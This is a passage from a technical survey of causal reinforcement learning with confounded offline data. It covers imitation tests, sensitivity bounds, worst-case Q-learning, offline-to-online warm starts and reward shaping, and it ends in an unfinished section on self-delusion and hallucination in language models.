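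Venkatesh and Malikopoulos also point out that their condition fails for a memoryless confounder, because past observations then carry no information about its present value. Their method therefore works only if the confounder persists over time, whereas the instruments of Fu and colleagues require that it does not. Anyone choosing between the two methods has to know how long the confounder lasts, even though they cannot observe it.

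Proxies are sometimes unnecessary if the hidden variables follow a simple pattern. *Two-way Deconfounder for Off-policy Evaluation in Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) assumes that each hidden variable is either fixed for a whole trajectory, like a person's education, or shared by all trajectories at a given time, like the weather. For 1,000 patients with 24 visits each, a neural network then has to estimate 1,024 sets of hidden values instead of 24,000. It estimates them together with the environment's behaviour and the doctors' policy. The assumption excludes hidden variables that vary by both patient and visit, such as how ill a particular patient looks today.

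### When an expert can be imitated anyway

An imitator usually has no recorded outcomes, so it cannot estimate how well any action works, but it may still be able to match the expert's results. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a test for a single decision. The test removes the arrows that leave the action from the causal graph, then checks whether the action and the outcome are independent given some set of variables the imitator can see. If such a set exists, the imitator will do as well as the expert if it copies the expert's action probabilities given those variables. If not, no imitation rule can guarantee the expert's performance in every environment with that graph.

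One example uses drone recordings of traffic. A driver decides whether to accelerate based on the positions and speeds of the cars and the tail light of the car in front, but the drone cannot see the tail light. In a simplified version where every variable has two values, the driver always makes the right choice and scores 1. An imitator that perfectly reproduces the driver's action probabilities scores 0.5, because the right choice depends on the light, which is on half the time regardless of what the drone sees. If the light influenced the driver but did not affect the outcome, the imitator could match the driver's score without seeing it.

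In the treatment example, severity influences both the doctors' choice of treatment and the patients' recovery, so the graph fails the test. A program that copies the doctors without seeing severity does slightly worse than they do.

Identifying an action's effect does not guarantee that an imitator can match the expert. Suppose an expert sees a coin toss and presses the matching button. A recorded light shows which button the expert pressed, and success requires the light to match the coin. Front-door adjustment can identify the effect of pressing each button, but an imitator that cannot see the coin will succeed half the time, while the expert always succeeds.

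*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the test to sequences of decisions. In one example, a car without a microphone learns from drivers who react to horns. If its cameras show the traffic in front, behind and to the side, the car can infer when another driver would sound a horn, and so match the human driver. In a simplified version of this example, removing the side cameras lowers the best possible score from 1 to 0.5.

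When a task involves several decisions, passing the usual back-door test at each step does not guarantee that an imitator can match the expert. Suppose an expert sees two coin tosses. The expert's first action reports the first coin, and the second reports whether the two coins differ. The expert succeeds because the two reports together reveal the second coin. The imitator learns whether the coins differ before the second action, so it can copy that action exactly. But it has to guess the first action, so it succeeds only half the time, even though both steps pass the test.

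Kumor and colleagues' test works backwards from the last decision. After checking each decision, it replaces the expert's rule there with the imitator's, then checks the preceding decision in the altered graph. This can also show that the imitator's later choice makes an early mistake harmless.

Both tests require a causal graph, which usually has to come from knowledge of the task. They check whether success is guaranteed in every environment with that graph, so a failed test does not rule out success in a particular one. Zhang and colleagues show that the probabilities in the data can sometimes make imitation possible even when the graph alone fails the test.

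### Separating what the expert knew from noise

The expert may not know everything that is hidden from the imitator. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) uses airline pricing as an example. Experts set profit margins knowing the seasonal demand and special events, and operating costs that they do not know about then shift the actual prices. An imitator should try to infer the demand but ignore the cost fluctuations. Because costs also affect the recorded history, a program that predicts prices from that history learns to reproduce the effects of both demand and costs.

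Shao and colleagues assume that each recorded action is the expert's intended action plus noise, and that the noise has no connection with the noise k or more steps earlier. The history up to k steps ago can then serve as an instrument, because it helps predict the present situation but is independent of the present noise. Writing h_t for the history at step t, they look for a policy π that satisfies

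E[a_t − π(h_t) | h_{t−k}] = 0

The experiments covered simulated ticket pricing and three simulated robots, using 40 demonstrations of 500 steps each. The new method imitated the expert more accurately than methods that ignored the noise, the expert's private information or both. In the ticket task, ordinary behaviour cloning, with or without history as input, scored about as poorly as random actions. By k = 20, the new method did little better there than one that ignored the expert's private information, because history that old contained little information about current demand.

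The user must know k or an upper limit for it, and generally cannot confirm that value from data. Shao and colleagues also warn that the method is unsuitable for many healthcare problems, where the effects of hidden variables are rarely just additive.

Self-delusion can remain after the noise is removed. The method estimates what the expert intended from a history of the expert's own actions, so when the imitator acts, it can mistake its actions for the expert's. The published guarantee accounts for this only through an error term for what the history doesn't show about the expert's knowledge, and that term grows with the square of the episode's length.

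### Bounds that need no causal assumptions

If none of these conditions is plausible, the records still limit the possible answers. In the treatment example, half the patients took the drug, and 45% of them recovered. We do not know how the other half would have fared on the drug, but between none and all of them would have recovered. The recovery rate with the drug therefore lies between

0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.225 and 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.725

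The same reasoning gives a range of 0.37 to 0.87 without the drug. For any outcome y between 0 and 1,

P(a) · E[y | a] ≤ E[y | do(a)] ≤ P(a) · E[y | a] + P(not a)

Each range contains its treatment's true value (0.65 and 0.50). But each range is as wide as the share of patients who did not receive that treatment, so collecting more charts would not narrow it. A treatment that doctors chose for 5% of patients would have a range 0.95 wide.

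Subtracting the ranges shows that the drug could lower the recovery rate by as much as 64.5 percentage points or raise it by as much as 35.5. With two actions, this range is always 100 points wide and includes zero, so without further assumptions the records can never show which of two treatments works better.

### Limiting the strength of the hidden cause

The *marginal sensitivity model* lies between assuming no hidden confounding and allowing any amount. It limits how far the hidden variable can shift the odds of an action, where the odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p):

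1/Λ ≤ odds(a | s, u) / odds(a | s) ≤ Λ

If Λ = 1, the hidden variable has no influence on the action. If Λ has no limit, the ranges are the ones given above. In the treatment example, the odds of getting the drug are 1 overall, 9 for severe patients and 1/9 for mild patients, so the true Λ is 9. Γ is also 9 here, but only by coincidence, because Γ compares probabilities under two hidden values.

To compute the bounds, we weight each treated patient by one over their chance of getting the drug, so a patient with a 90% chance represents about 1.1 patients and one with a 10% chance represents ten. We do not know these chances, but the model limits them. When half the patients take the drug, each weight must be between 1 + 1/Λ and 1 + Λ, and the weights must average two so that 500 treated patients represent all 1,000.

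The lower bound gives as little weight as possible to the treated patients who recovered. With Λ = 9, these 225 patients must represent at least 225 × 10/9 = 250 of the 1,000, so the recovery rate is at least 0.25. The upper bound gives as little weight as possible to the 275 treated patients who did not recover. They must represent at least 306 patients, so the recovery rate is at most 0.69.

| Limit on hidden influence | Recovery with the drug | Recovery without the drug |
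|---|---|---|
| Λ = 1 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Λ = 2 | 0.34 to 0.59 | 0.61 to 0.81 |
| Λ = 4 | 0.28 to 0.66 | 0.46 to 0.84 |
| Λ = 9 | 0.25 to 0.69 | 0.41 to 0.86 |
| No limit | 0.225 to 0.725 | 0.37 to 0.87 |
| True value | 0.65 | 0.50 |

With Λ = 2, neither range contains the true value. The ranges also do not overlap, so an analyst who assumed this limit would conclude that the drug does harm and claim to have allowed for hidden confounding. The ranges begin to overlap at about Λ = 2.1, and each contains its true value once Λ reaches about 3.7. A limit well below 9 is enough because the bounds allow for a hidden variable that predicts recovery perfectly, while severity predicts it only partly.

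We cannot tell from the records which row to use, because they fit doctors who prescribe at random (Λ = 1) equally well. Analysts sometimes look for a plausible limit by hiding a recorded variable and measuring how much it influenced treatment. In the intensive-care records that Pace and colleagues used, Γ was 1.2 for intoxication, 13 for a heart diagnosis and 48 for age. These figures make a small limit hard to defend, but they do not measure how strongly unrecorded variables influenced treatment.

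Pace and colleagues also note that bounds of this kind tend to be wide and often work poorly for long sequences or large numbers of states. Wide bounds can still help an online learner decide which actions to try first.

Without interaction, a cautious program that relies on the bounds would still make the wrong choice in this example. In every row, the lower bound on the recovery rate is higher without the drug, so a program that picks the option with the higher lower bound withholds it. With the correct limit, Λ = 9, the bounds correctly guarantee a recovery rate of at least 0.41, and the program achieves 0.50, but every patient would have done better on the drug.

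### Q-learning for the worst case

In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li and colleagues build the assumption-free lower bound into Q-learning. Writing r_min for the lowest possible reward and V_low(s) for the highest lower bound available in state s, their *causal Bellman equation* is

Q_low(s, a) = P(a | s) · (E[r | s, a] + γ · E[V_low(s′) | s, a]) + P(not a | s) · (r_min + γ · min V_low)

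The first part of the equation uses the outcomes observed when the demonstrator chose the action. The second part covers cases where the demonstrator chose something else, and assumes that the action would have earned the lowest reward and led to the worst state. In the treatment example, which has a single decision and a lowest reward of zero, the equation gives 0.225 for the drug and 0.37 for no drug.

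The neural-network version, Causal DQN, updates its estimates for every action after each recorded step. The action the demonstrator took gets the usual Q-learning target, and the others get the worst-case target. To find the worst state, Causal DQN samples states at random and picks the one with the lowest estimated value, so it only approximates the bound.

The assumption about the worst state can make the bound very low. Suppose the same choice of treatment recurs every month, severity is redrawn each time and γ is 0.9. The lower bound on the long-run value of always withholding the drug is then 3.7, while the true value is 5.0. If the states that could follow also include a single state with a value of zero, such as death, the lower bound falls to 0.67, even if no patient in the charts has died.

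In the twelve masked Atari games, Causal DQN matched the demonstrator's average score but had to find different ways to play. In Pong, it learned to send the ball into the corners, where the computer opponent could not return it. In Boxing, where it could see only the left half of the ring, it stayed there and defended. In Gopher, a game about protecting carrots from a burrowing animal, the demonstrator followed the animal underground. Causal DQN could not see the tunnels, so it waited near the centre and moved when the animal began to surface, scoring 7,327 to the demonstrator's 5,481. It beat the demonstrator in seven games but did much worse in some others, such as Breakout, where it scored 131 to 219.

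These results may come partly from imitation. Suppose two actions have the same recorded success rate, 0.6, but the demonstrator chose one 90% of the time and the other 10%. Their lower bounds are 0.54 and 0.06, so the program strongly favours the action the demonstrator chose more often. This is useful when the demonstrator is skilled, as it was in these games. The main comparison includes three ordinary versions of DQN but no behaviour cloning, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from copying. Copying would not normally beat the demonstrator, although always choosing the demonstrator's most frequent action can remove occasional mistakes. The demonstrator also supplied new play throughout training, so the program never had to learn from a small, fixed dataset.

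### Penalising disagreement between possible worlds

Pace and colleagues use a milder form of pessimism than assuming the worst case, based on their measure of delphic uncertainty. They train several models that fit the same records but differ in how they represent the hidden variable. Each model infers a distribution over hidden values from a whole trajectory, then predicts the doctors' actions and the return that followed from those values and the recorded state. The program then uses the model to estimate the value of its own policy, reweighting the recorded actions by how much more or less often that policy would choose them.

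The variance of these estimates across the models is the delphic uncertainty, u_d(s, a). The program subtracts it from the target in each Bellman update, multiplied by a constant λ that sets the strength of the penalty:

new target = old target − λ · u_d(s, a)

Pace and colleagues add this penalty to CQL. They vary the networks and the initial assumptions about the hidden variable so that the models are more likely to disagree where the records permit it.

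The penalty makes the program avoid actions whose value depends heavily on the hidden variable, but it doesn't indicate whether those actions are better or worse than they look. Suppose the program compares two models of the treatment example, the true one and one in which doctors prescribe at random. The drug's value is 0.65 under the true model and 0.45 under the other, with a variance of 0.010. The value of no drug is 0.50 under the true model and 0.74 under the other, with a variance of 0.0144. If the program applies the penalty to the recorded rates, it prefers the drug only when λ exceeds about 66, and both adjusted values are then negative. The penalty is more useful when only some of the actions are confounded.

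The team's sepsis simulation is such a case. The hidden diabetes diagnosis affects how a patient responds to vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but not to the other treatments. Delphic uncertainty was correctly highest for vasopressors. Over ten runs, the penalised program achieved higher returns than CQL and behaviour cloning, and its advantage grew as the doctors relied more on the hidden diagnosis.

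Results on the intensive-care records were similar. With all 14 chosen variables removed, the penalised program scored 62.2, about three points above both CQL and behaviour cloning. Pace and colleagues also removed the variables one at a time. For the six with the greatest influence on treatment (Γ above 10), the penalty raised CQL's score by an average of 3.4 points. For the other eight, the average gain was 0.3 points, less than the uncertainty in a typical score. With nothing removed, the penalised program scored only 0.6 points below plain CQL.

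In a separate test, six clinicians watched simulated patients and ranked the programs' treatment choices without knowing which program had made them. Pace and colleagues report that the rankings also supported the method, though this was a small test with simulated patients.

Unlike the causal Bellman equation, this method does not provide a lower bound. The program trains only a handful of the models that could fit the records, and if they all have the same error about the hidden variable, their predictions will agree and the penalty will be small. Fitting them also takes extra computation, which Pace and colleagues expect to become substantial for large, heavily confounded problems.

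## Using confounded records to speed up online learning

Records that cannot show which action is best may still save an online learner some trials. Researchers judge such a learner by its *regret*, the total reward it loses, compared with the best policy, while finding out what works. In the treatment example, the drug raises the average chance of recovery by 0.15, so each patient who goes without it adds 0.15 to the regret. Old records help if they bring the regret below that of a learner that starts with no data, but they can also raise it.

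### What ordinary methods carry over

A program that moves from offline to online training usually keeps some combination of its value estimates, the offline records and a tendency to stay close to the old policy. Juliani and colleagues observe that people who pre-train controllers this way generally assume that the agent that produced the records had the same sensors as the agent they are tuning. If it did, the recorded transitions and rewards also describe what will happen when the new agent acts, so the same update can use both old and new experience. If the earlier agent could sense more, that update mixes P(s′ | s, a) from the records with P(s′ | s, do(a)) from the new trials.

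Biased starting values do the least lasting damage. Suppose a program starts with the recorded rates, 0.45 with the drug and 0.74 without it, and moves a treatment's estimate 5% of the way towards each new result. The error from the starting value then shrinks by 5% with every trial of that treatment. After 21 trials of each treatment, the expected estimates are in the correct order. But estimates that move this fast are noisy, and a greedy program would not try the drug at all.

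The records do more harm if they stay in the *replay buffer*, the store of past experience from which a program draws its training examples. With the doctors' 1,000 charts in the buffer, as calculated earlier, the pooled estimates rank the treatments correctly only after about 970 new trials of each. Without the charts, 100 new trials of each treatment would separate the two by 0.15, a little over twice the standard error of 0.07. With ten times as many charts in the buffer, the program would need ten times as many new trials.

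Some programs draw a fixed share of every training batch from the old records, often half. With a share of half, new trials never correct the ranking, however the program divides new patients between the treatments. If it divides them equally, its estimates settle at 0.55 with the drug and 0.62 without it, and the drug would rank first only if the records' share fell below about 34%.

A penalty for leaving the old policy causes a different problem. A common version subtracts τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the old one from the expected reward. The best policy under this penalty is

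π(a | s) ∝ π_β(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/τ)

where π_β is the behaviour policy. The doctors gave the drug to half of all patients. With τ = 0.1 and the values from their records, the program prescribes it to only 5%. With the correct values, it prescribes it to 82%, and the penalty holds it back from the other 18%. The doctors' policy was worth staying close to because they could see severity, and the penalty cannot pass that ability on to the program.

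### Capping an optimistic learner

Many online learners explore by *optimism*. They give each action the highest value that is still plausible and choose the action with the highest such value. In a bandit, a standard choice is

upper value of a = average reward from a + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of trials so far and n is the number of trials of a. An action that the learner has seldom tried gets a large bonus, which shrinks as evidence accumulates. The learner therefore has to try a bad action many times before it can be confident that the action is bad.

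Bareinboim and colleagues begin their treatment of offline-to-online learning with bandits and then extend it to sequences of decisions. The basic idea is to carry over a limit on how good each action could be. In *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025), this limit is the upper end of the assumption-free range. Suppose the demonstrator chose an action in 90% of the records and succeeded 20% of the time. If success scores 1, imposing that action can be worth at most

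0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28

For each action, the learner uses the smaller of the action's ordinary upper value and this cap. Suppose the action above is really worth 0.2 and the only alternative is worth 0.5. An ordinary optimistic learner would try the worse action about 160 times in its first 10,000 trials. A capped learner would almost never try it, because the upper value of the alternative is very unlikely to fall below 0.28.

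The same argument applies to regret in any bandit. An ordinary optimistic learner tries an inferior action a number of times roughly proportional to ln t / Δ², where Δ is the shortfall from the best action's value. As long as its confidence bounds hold, a capped learner skips every action whose cap is below the best action's value. Inferior actions with higher caps still add about as much regret as before. Valid caps are also safe to use because they are never below an action's true value.

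The records in this example do not rule out the inferior action a on their own. That would require the upper bound for a to be below the lower bound for some other action b. With rewards between 0 and 1, the upper bound for a is at least 1 − P(a), and the lower bound for b is at most P(b). Since P(a) and P(b) cannot add up to more than 1, the upper bound for a is never below the lower bound for b, however many actions there are. The upper bound of 0.28 starts to save trials only once the learner's own experience has shown that another action is worth more than that.

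In the treatment example, the caps save almost nothing. They are 0.725 with the drug and 0.87 without it, and both are above 0.65, the value of the best treatment. The learner begins by withholding the drug, which has the lower cap, and first prescribes it after about 210 patients. But an uncapped learner would withhold the drug from nearly 500 of its first 10,000 patients anyway, so the caps mostly change the order of the trials. (These counts, like those below, follow the average results and ignore random variation.)

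A second set of records can help if it comes from people with different habits. Li and colleagues compute an upper bound from each dataset and keep the lowest. Suppose a second clinic has the same mix of patients, but its doctors give the drug to 10% of severe patients and 90% of mild ones. In their charts, 85% of treated patients recover and 26% of untreated ones. The cap for withholding the drug is then

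0.5 × 0.26 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.63

This is below 0.65, so an optimistic learner that uses both sets of charts will almost never withhold the drug. The speedup comes entirely from the second clinic's charts, even though their recovery rates are as biased as the first clinic's, but in the opposite direction.

### Correcting the records before using them

If the records contain enough information to identify the effect of each action, an online learner can use much more of them. *Provably Efficient Causal Reinforcement Learning with Confounded Observational Data* (Wang, Yang and Wang, 2020) studies a case in which the records include variables that the online agent cannot see when it acts. For example, someone might later add the doctors' first impressions of severity to the charts, while the program still has to choose treatments without them.

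The algorithm, *deconfounded optimistic value iteration* (DOVI), fits one set of parameters to both the old records and the new trials. It assumes that expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a list of d features. For an old record, the features describe the state, the action and the extra variable u. In a new trial, u is unknown, so DOVI averages the features over the values u could take in that state. Old records therefore provide evidence of how the drug works in severe or mild cases, while new trials show its average effect. DOVI then explores optimistically, adding a bonus for actions whose effects are still uncertain given the adjusted records.

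Wang and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, the regret is at most proportional to

Δ_H · √(d³H³T)

where H is the number of steps in an episode and T is the total number of online steps. The square root is the usual bound for learning online with no records. The factor Δ_H measures how much the new trials add to what the adjusted records already determine. When both kinds of data are spread evenly over the features, with n recorded episodes and K new ones, it is approximately

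√ln(1 + K/(n + d))

With 10 features and 1,000 new episodes, this factor is about 2.1 without records and 0.10 with 100,000 records, so the bound is roughly 20 times lower. When n grows as the square of K, the paper gives the factor's rate of decrease as n^(−1/2), but its formula implies the slower rate n^(−1/4). The conclusion that enough informative records can make the regret very small still holds.

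In the treatment example, if the 1,000 charts included severity, the program could adjust for it and estimate the drug's effect as 0.15 with a standard error of 0.038. Matching that precision with new trials alone would take about 650 randomly assigned patients. The 1,000 charts are no more informative than this smaller trial because the doctors gave the drug to only 50 mild patients and withheld it from only 50 severe ones.

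DOVI requires that the extra variable satisfy the back-door criterion. It also requires either the variable's distribution in each state or the averaged features themselves. A second version, DOVI⁺, handles unrecorded confounders if the records contain an intermediate step that permits front-door adjustment. It treats this step as an additional stage, which doubles the length of each episode.

Wang and colleagues compare their guarantee with that of an earlier method based on bounds. The earlier method makes weaker assumptions, but its long-run regret matches that of online learning without records. DOVI's regret bound is smaller by the factor Δ_H for any number of trials. The earlier method's bounds mainly help a learner avoid some early mistakes, while DOVI's adjusted records count as additional evidence about every action they cover.

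### What a naive warm start costs

Adjustment fails if the records lack a suitable variable, and an optimistic learner that uses them anyway can do far worse than one without records. Suppose the learner treats the doctors' 1,000 charts as its own past trials. Its value estimates are wrong, but its exploration bonuses are already small because it counts 500 trials of each treatment. It withholds the drug from about 2,000 patients before first prescribing it. A learner that started with no records would have withheld it from about 260 of those patients.

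In *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023) tested this in a simulation with eight state variables, four actions and episodes of four steps. At each step, a hidden variable randomly took one of four values. For each value, the behaviour policy chose one particular action half the time and each of the other three one time in six. Overall, it chose all four actions equally often, so the records covered every action well.

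Three versions of a standard optimistic algorithm then learned over 250 new episodes. One had no records. Another treated the records as if it had collected them itself. The third used them only to compute caps, with the marginal sensitivity model limiting how strongly the hidden variable could influence the recorded actions. At every step, it used the smaller of the cap and its ordinary optimistic estimate. Averaged over 200 repetitions, the capped learner's total regret was less than half that of the learner without records. The learner that treated the records as its own had more than ten times the regret of the learner without records.

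Bruns-Smith and Zhou describe the pooled version as a simplified form of DOVI and use it to show what happens when DOVI's assumptions fail. It had no extra variable to adjust for, so its result is not evidence against DOVI's adjustment. The capped version also had an advantage that no real user would have, because the researchers could calculate the correct limit, Λ = 3, from the simulation's own probabilities.

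A limit that is too low can undo the benefit. In the treatment example, the true Λ is 9. With Λ = 2, the cap for the drug is 0.59, below its true value of 0.65. An optimistic learner would then withhold the drug from about 2,000 patients before trying it, as many as if it had pooled the charts. Bruns-Smith and Zhou's rule, which ignores a cap once the learner's own estimate is higher, would help it recover quickly, but only after it had tried the drug.

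A generous limit is safer but gives looser caps, especially in long tasks. Bruns-Smith and Zhou compared ordinary values with worst-case ones in a simple system where the next state is θ times the present one plus noise. Their bound on the difference grows only with the logarithm of Λ. If θ is between −1 and 1, so that disturbances die out, the bound grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. It grows with the square of the number of steps if θ is 1, and exponentially if θ is larger.

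They also applied their worst-case method to intensive-care records of sepsis, with a reward of 1 for leaving hospital and −1 for death. An ordinary offline method learned a policy with a strongly positive estimated value for most patients. When they allowed for hidden confounding with Λ = 2, the policy's average worst-case value was slightly negative. At Λ = 3, even the policy designed for the worst case had a mostly negative value. These worst-case values are lower bounds, whereas a warm start needs upper bounds, but both come from the same range of possible environments. With upper bounds from records like these, an online learner would probably still have to do most of its exploring.

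### Rewards that point towards promising states

In a long task, a learner may have to act for some time before it receives any useful reward. *Reward shaping* adds a signal along the way. A designer gives each state a *potential* φ(s), a rough guess at its value, and replaces each reward with

r′ = r + φ(s′) − φ(s)

The learner gets a bonus for moving to a state with higher potential and loses it if it returns. Over an episode, the added terms cancel except for the potential of the starting state, provided the final potential is zero. That remainder is the same for every policy, so the best policy does not change. A poor potential can still misdirect the learner for a long time.

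The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, which the learner does not know. Li and colleagues replace it with an upper bound from confounded records. Their equation mirrors the causal Bellman equation for the worst case:

V_up(s) = maxₐ [ P(a | s) · (E[r | s, a] + E[V_up(s′) | s, a]) + P(not a | s) · (r_max + max V_up) ]

Here r_max is the highest possible reward. The second part assumes that, whenever the demonstrator chose a different action, action a would have earned r_max and led to the best state. To keep the bound from growing too large, the program limits the value of that state to what a learner could earn in the remaining steps.

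An invented example of a walking robot shows why the source of the potential matters. The robot can take a small or a big step. When it is unstable, only one of the two will steady it and move it forward, and a coin toss that it cannot see decides which. When it is stable, small steps keep it stable and moving. One demonstrator sees the toss and always takes the right step when unstable, while another always takes the wrong one. Li and colleagues computed these values from the two sets of recordings:

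| Source of the potential | Unstable | Stable | Bonus for becoming stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 5.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Good demonstrator, ordinary method | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator, ordinary method | −23 | −42 | −19 |
| Upper bounds from both | 9.0 | 9.5 | 0.5 |

The good demonstrator never suffers from instability, so that demonstrator's recordings make stability look worthless. The upper bounds are 4 points too high in both states, but this is harmless because shaping uses only the difference between potentials.

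Upper bounds do not always preserve differences this well. In the earlier referral example, the recovery rate is 0.70 with the family doctor and at best 0.65 at the hospital, but the assumption-free upper bound for the hospital is 0.87. Shaping with this bound would encourage referral until the learner's own results showed that the family doctor was better.

Li and colleagues combined the potential with an optimistic form of Q-learning. The shaped value of an action is its true value minus the potential of the state. If the potential is an upper bound, no shaped value can be above zero, so estimates that start at zero are still optimistic. The original algorithm starts its estimates at the highest return imaginable, which is often far too high.

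They prove a regret bound that divides state–action pairs into two groups. For pairs that the potential helps identify as clearly inferior, the bound grows with H⁵, where H is the number of steps in an episode. For the rest, it grows with H⁶, as in the original algorithm. In episodes of 20 steps, the first group's contribution is about 20 times smaller than it would otherwise be. The theorem does not establish how many pairs will fall into the first group, which depends on how tight the bounds are.

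The experiments used four small grid worlds where wind could push the agent off course. The demonstrators could sense the wind, but the learner could not. Three of the worlds contained lava. A cautious demonstrator took a long, safe route, and an adventurous one took a short route beside the lava, moving only when the air was still. Potentials computed from these demonstrations by ordinary methods led the learner towards the short route, where the wind kept pushing it into the lava. With the causal upper bounds, the learner soon found the best route. One maze also contained three coins, only one of which was worth the risk for an agent that could not sense the wind, and the learner found the right policy there too.

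In the fourth world, which had no lava, the causal potential did no better than the other potentials. The unshaped algorithm did badly in all four worlds. Li and colleagues had expected this because the algorithm assumes rewards between 0 and 1, and these worlds had penalties. The comparison with other potentials is therefore better evidence for the causal method than the comparison with no shaping.

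### A hopping robot without all its sensors

Juliani and colleagues extended this method to continuous states and actions, using the simulated robots with missing sensor readings described earlier. Shaping with ordinary CQL values had made the online learner worse on average, and they wanted to know whether causal upper bounds would do better.

The equation cannot be applied directly, because the probability of any exact action is zero when actions are continuous, and searching all states for the best one is impossible. The team made several substitutions:

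- A fitted bell curve supplies a probability density in place of the probability of an action.
- An average over recorded actions replaces the maximum, on the assumption that the demonstrators were competent.
- The program looks for the best state among those it could plausibly have reached from the current one, instead of among all states.

These changes make the calculation feasible, but the result is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. The potentials the robots used are therefore outside the scope of the theorem, which proves that the exact equation has a unique solution and that this solution is a valid bound.

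Hopper, the one-legged robot, scores about 3,300 when the learner can read all the robot's sensors. The table shows the average of the best scores over five training runs. The learner with memory used no old records, and its average covers three runs.

| Missing readings | No shaping | CQL shaping | Memory, no shaping | Causal shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torso angle | 2,073 | 1,778 | 562 | 2,252 |
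| Thigh angle | 1,450 | 1,096 | 2,432 | 2,762 |
| Forward speed | 3,321 | 1,038 | 2,878 | 3,183 |
| All four angles | 304 | 557 | 460 | 305 |
| All four rotation speeds | 372 | 422 | 3,468 | 1,442 |

Causal shaping helped most clearly when the thigh angle was missing. Without that reading, the robot lacks the information it needs to control the joint that powers its hop. Causal shaping nearly doubled the score, while CQL shaping lowered it. Scores varied a good deal between runs, with standard deviations of 836 for causal shaping and 1,123 for no shaping. The difference between those two averages is about twice its standard error. When the torso angle was missing, the difference was much smaller than its standard error. When all four angles were missing, none of the methods produced a useful hop.

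Across all 18 tasks with the four walking robots and a robotic hand, causal shaping averaged 1.29 times the score of the unshaped learner. This average depends heavily on the Hopper task without rotation speeds, and drops to 1.14 if we leave that task out. The median over all 18 tasks is 1.09. Causal shaping beat no shaping in 15 tasks, though often by a small margin, and was consistently safer than CQL shaping.

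The learner with memory makes the results harder to interpret. It did far better than causal shaping when the Hopper lacked its rotation speeds, probably because successive angles show how fast a joint is turning. It also scored 7,957 on the two-legged HalfCheetah without the angle of its front tip, against 2,055 for causal shaping. On Ant, the four-legged robot, it failed almost completely. A missing joint angle persists over time, so it is not a memoryless confounder, and a learner without memory faces a partially observed task even after the confounding is removed. Some of the lost performance in these experiments therefore came from partial observability, not from the confounded records, and no potential that depends only on the visible state could fully restore it.

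To find out when causal shaping helps, Juliani and colleagues measured how strongly each missing reading in Hopper was associated with future reward, given the remaining readings and the action. Shaping tended to help more when this association was stronger, except when the missing readings were essential to the task. They also varied the quality of the recordings. Expert data alone gave the best results, and a mixture of expert and weaker data did about as well but took slightly longer. Weaker data alone still gave better results than no shaping.

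### Discarding, adjusting or bounding

Whether to use the confounded records depends on how hard it is to run new trials and how much is known about the records. When trials are easy to run, discarding the records is often sensible. In the treatment example, 200 randomised patients give a usable answer, and adding the charts can only distort it. A program might still keep a network's general skills, such as recognising objects in camera images, and relearn the values of actions from new data.

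Adjustment saves the most online trials when the records include the confounder or a suitable intermediate variable. It requires a correct causal graph, because the learner gives adjusted records as much weight as its own trials. If the graph omits another hidden confounder, the adjusted records are still biased, and the learner pools them with its trials without discounting them.

Bounds require less, and assumption-free bounds need only a known range of rewards, records from the same population, and enough records to estimate the frequencies. Bruns-Smith and Zhou also derive confidence intervals for their bounds when the archive is finite. Caps help most where demonstrators often took a bad action, or where several groups of demonstrators had different habits. They help little with actions that are rare in the records. For long tasks, the limit on hidden influence determines whether the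 caps are tight enough to be useful, and an analyst cannot determine that limit from the records.

New trials can help with this choice if the program keeps their results separate from the charts. Among 100 patients randomised to the drug, the expected recovery rate would be 0.65, compared with 0.45 in the charts, a difference of nearly four standard errors. A gap that large would be good evidence that the charts are confounded or come from a different population, and a reason to stop pooling the data. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the charts are reliable, since it would apply only to the states and treatments in the trial.

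## What is known about language models

People usually know things that they leave out of their writing. A reviewer who names a paper's author has probably seen the title page, but the review contains only the name. A language model trained on such text can learn that the name is usually right. When the model names an author in its own answer, it has seen no title page, but it may continue as if the name were as reliable as one given by a reviewer.

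Douglas and colleagues give an example of how self-delusion could contribute to *hallucination*, in which a model produces plausible but false statements. Someone asks a model about a research paper, and the model guesses that the author is "Maxwell". The guess is now part of the text the model is continuing, so the model may keep treating Maxwell as the author in later sentences.

Suppose ten people are equally likely to have written a paper, and writers who name its author are right 95% of the time. If a writer names Maxwell, the probability that Maxwell wrote the paper is 0.95, but if the model picks the name at random, the probability is still 0.10. A model that treats its own guess as a writer's statement will go on to describe Maxwell's university and earlier papers as if the attribution were almost certain.

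In a conversation, the user's words are observations and the model's words are its own actions. Ortega and colleagues illustrate what happens when a model confuses the two. In their invented example, a fast-food assistant keeps announcing cheeseburgers after a customer has twice said that the menu has tacos. Douglas and colleagues tested only small models on simple games. Both papers offer a hypothesis about hallucination in full-scale language models but don't test it.

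Self-delusion is difficult to test for because a model can stay consistent with a false claim without having inferred anything about the facts. Writers seldom contradict themselves, even when they are wrong, so a good predictor of text will tend to stay consistent with earlier claims, true or false. A model may also make new mistakes because its earlier ones suggest a careless writer. That would still be self-delusion, but the hidden variable would be the writer's competence rather than the author of the paper.

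### Where the first false claim comes from

Self-delusion cannot explain why the model first named Maxwell, because no earlier output of its own could have misled it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace such guesses to the statistics of training and to how developers grade models. They asked an open-source model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

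Their proof relates writing true statements to an easier task, sorting plausible statements into valid and false ones. The sorting test contains equal numbers of each, and the model sorts them by how much probability it gives them. If V is the set of valid statements and E the set of false ones, then

rate of false statements ≥ 2 · (rate of sorting errors) − |V|/|E| − δ

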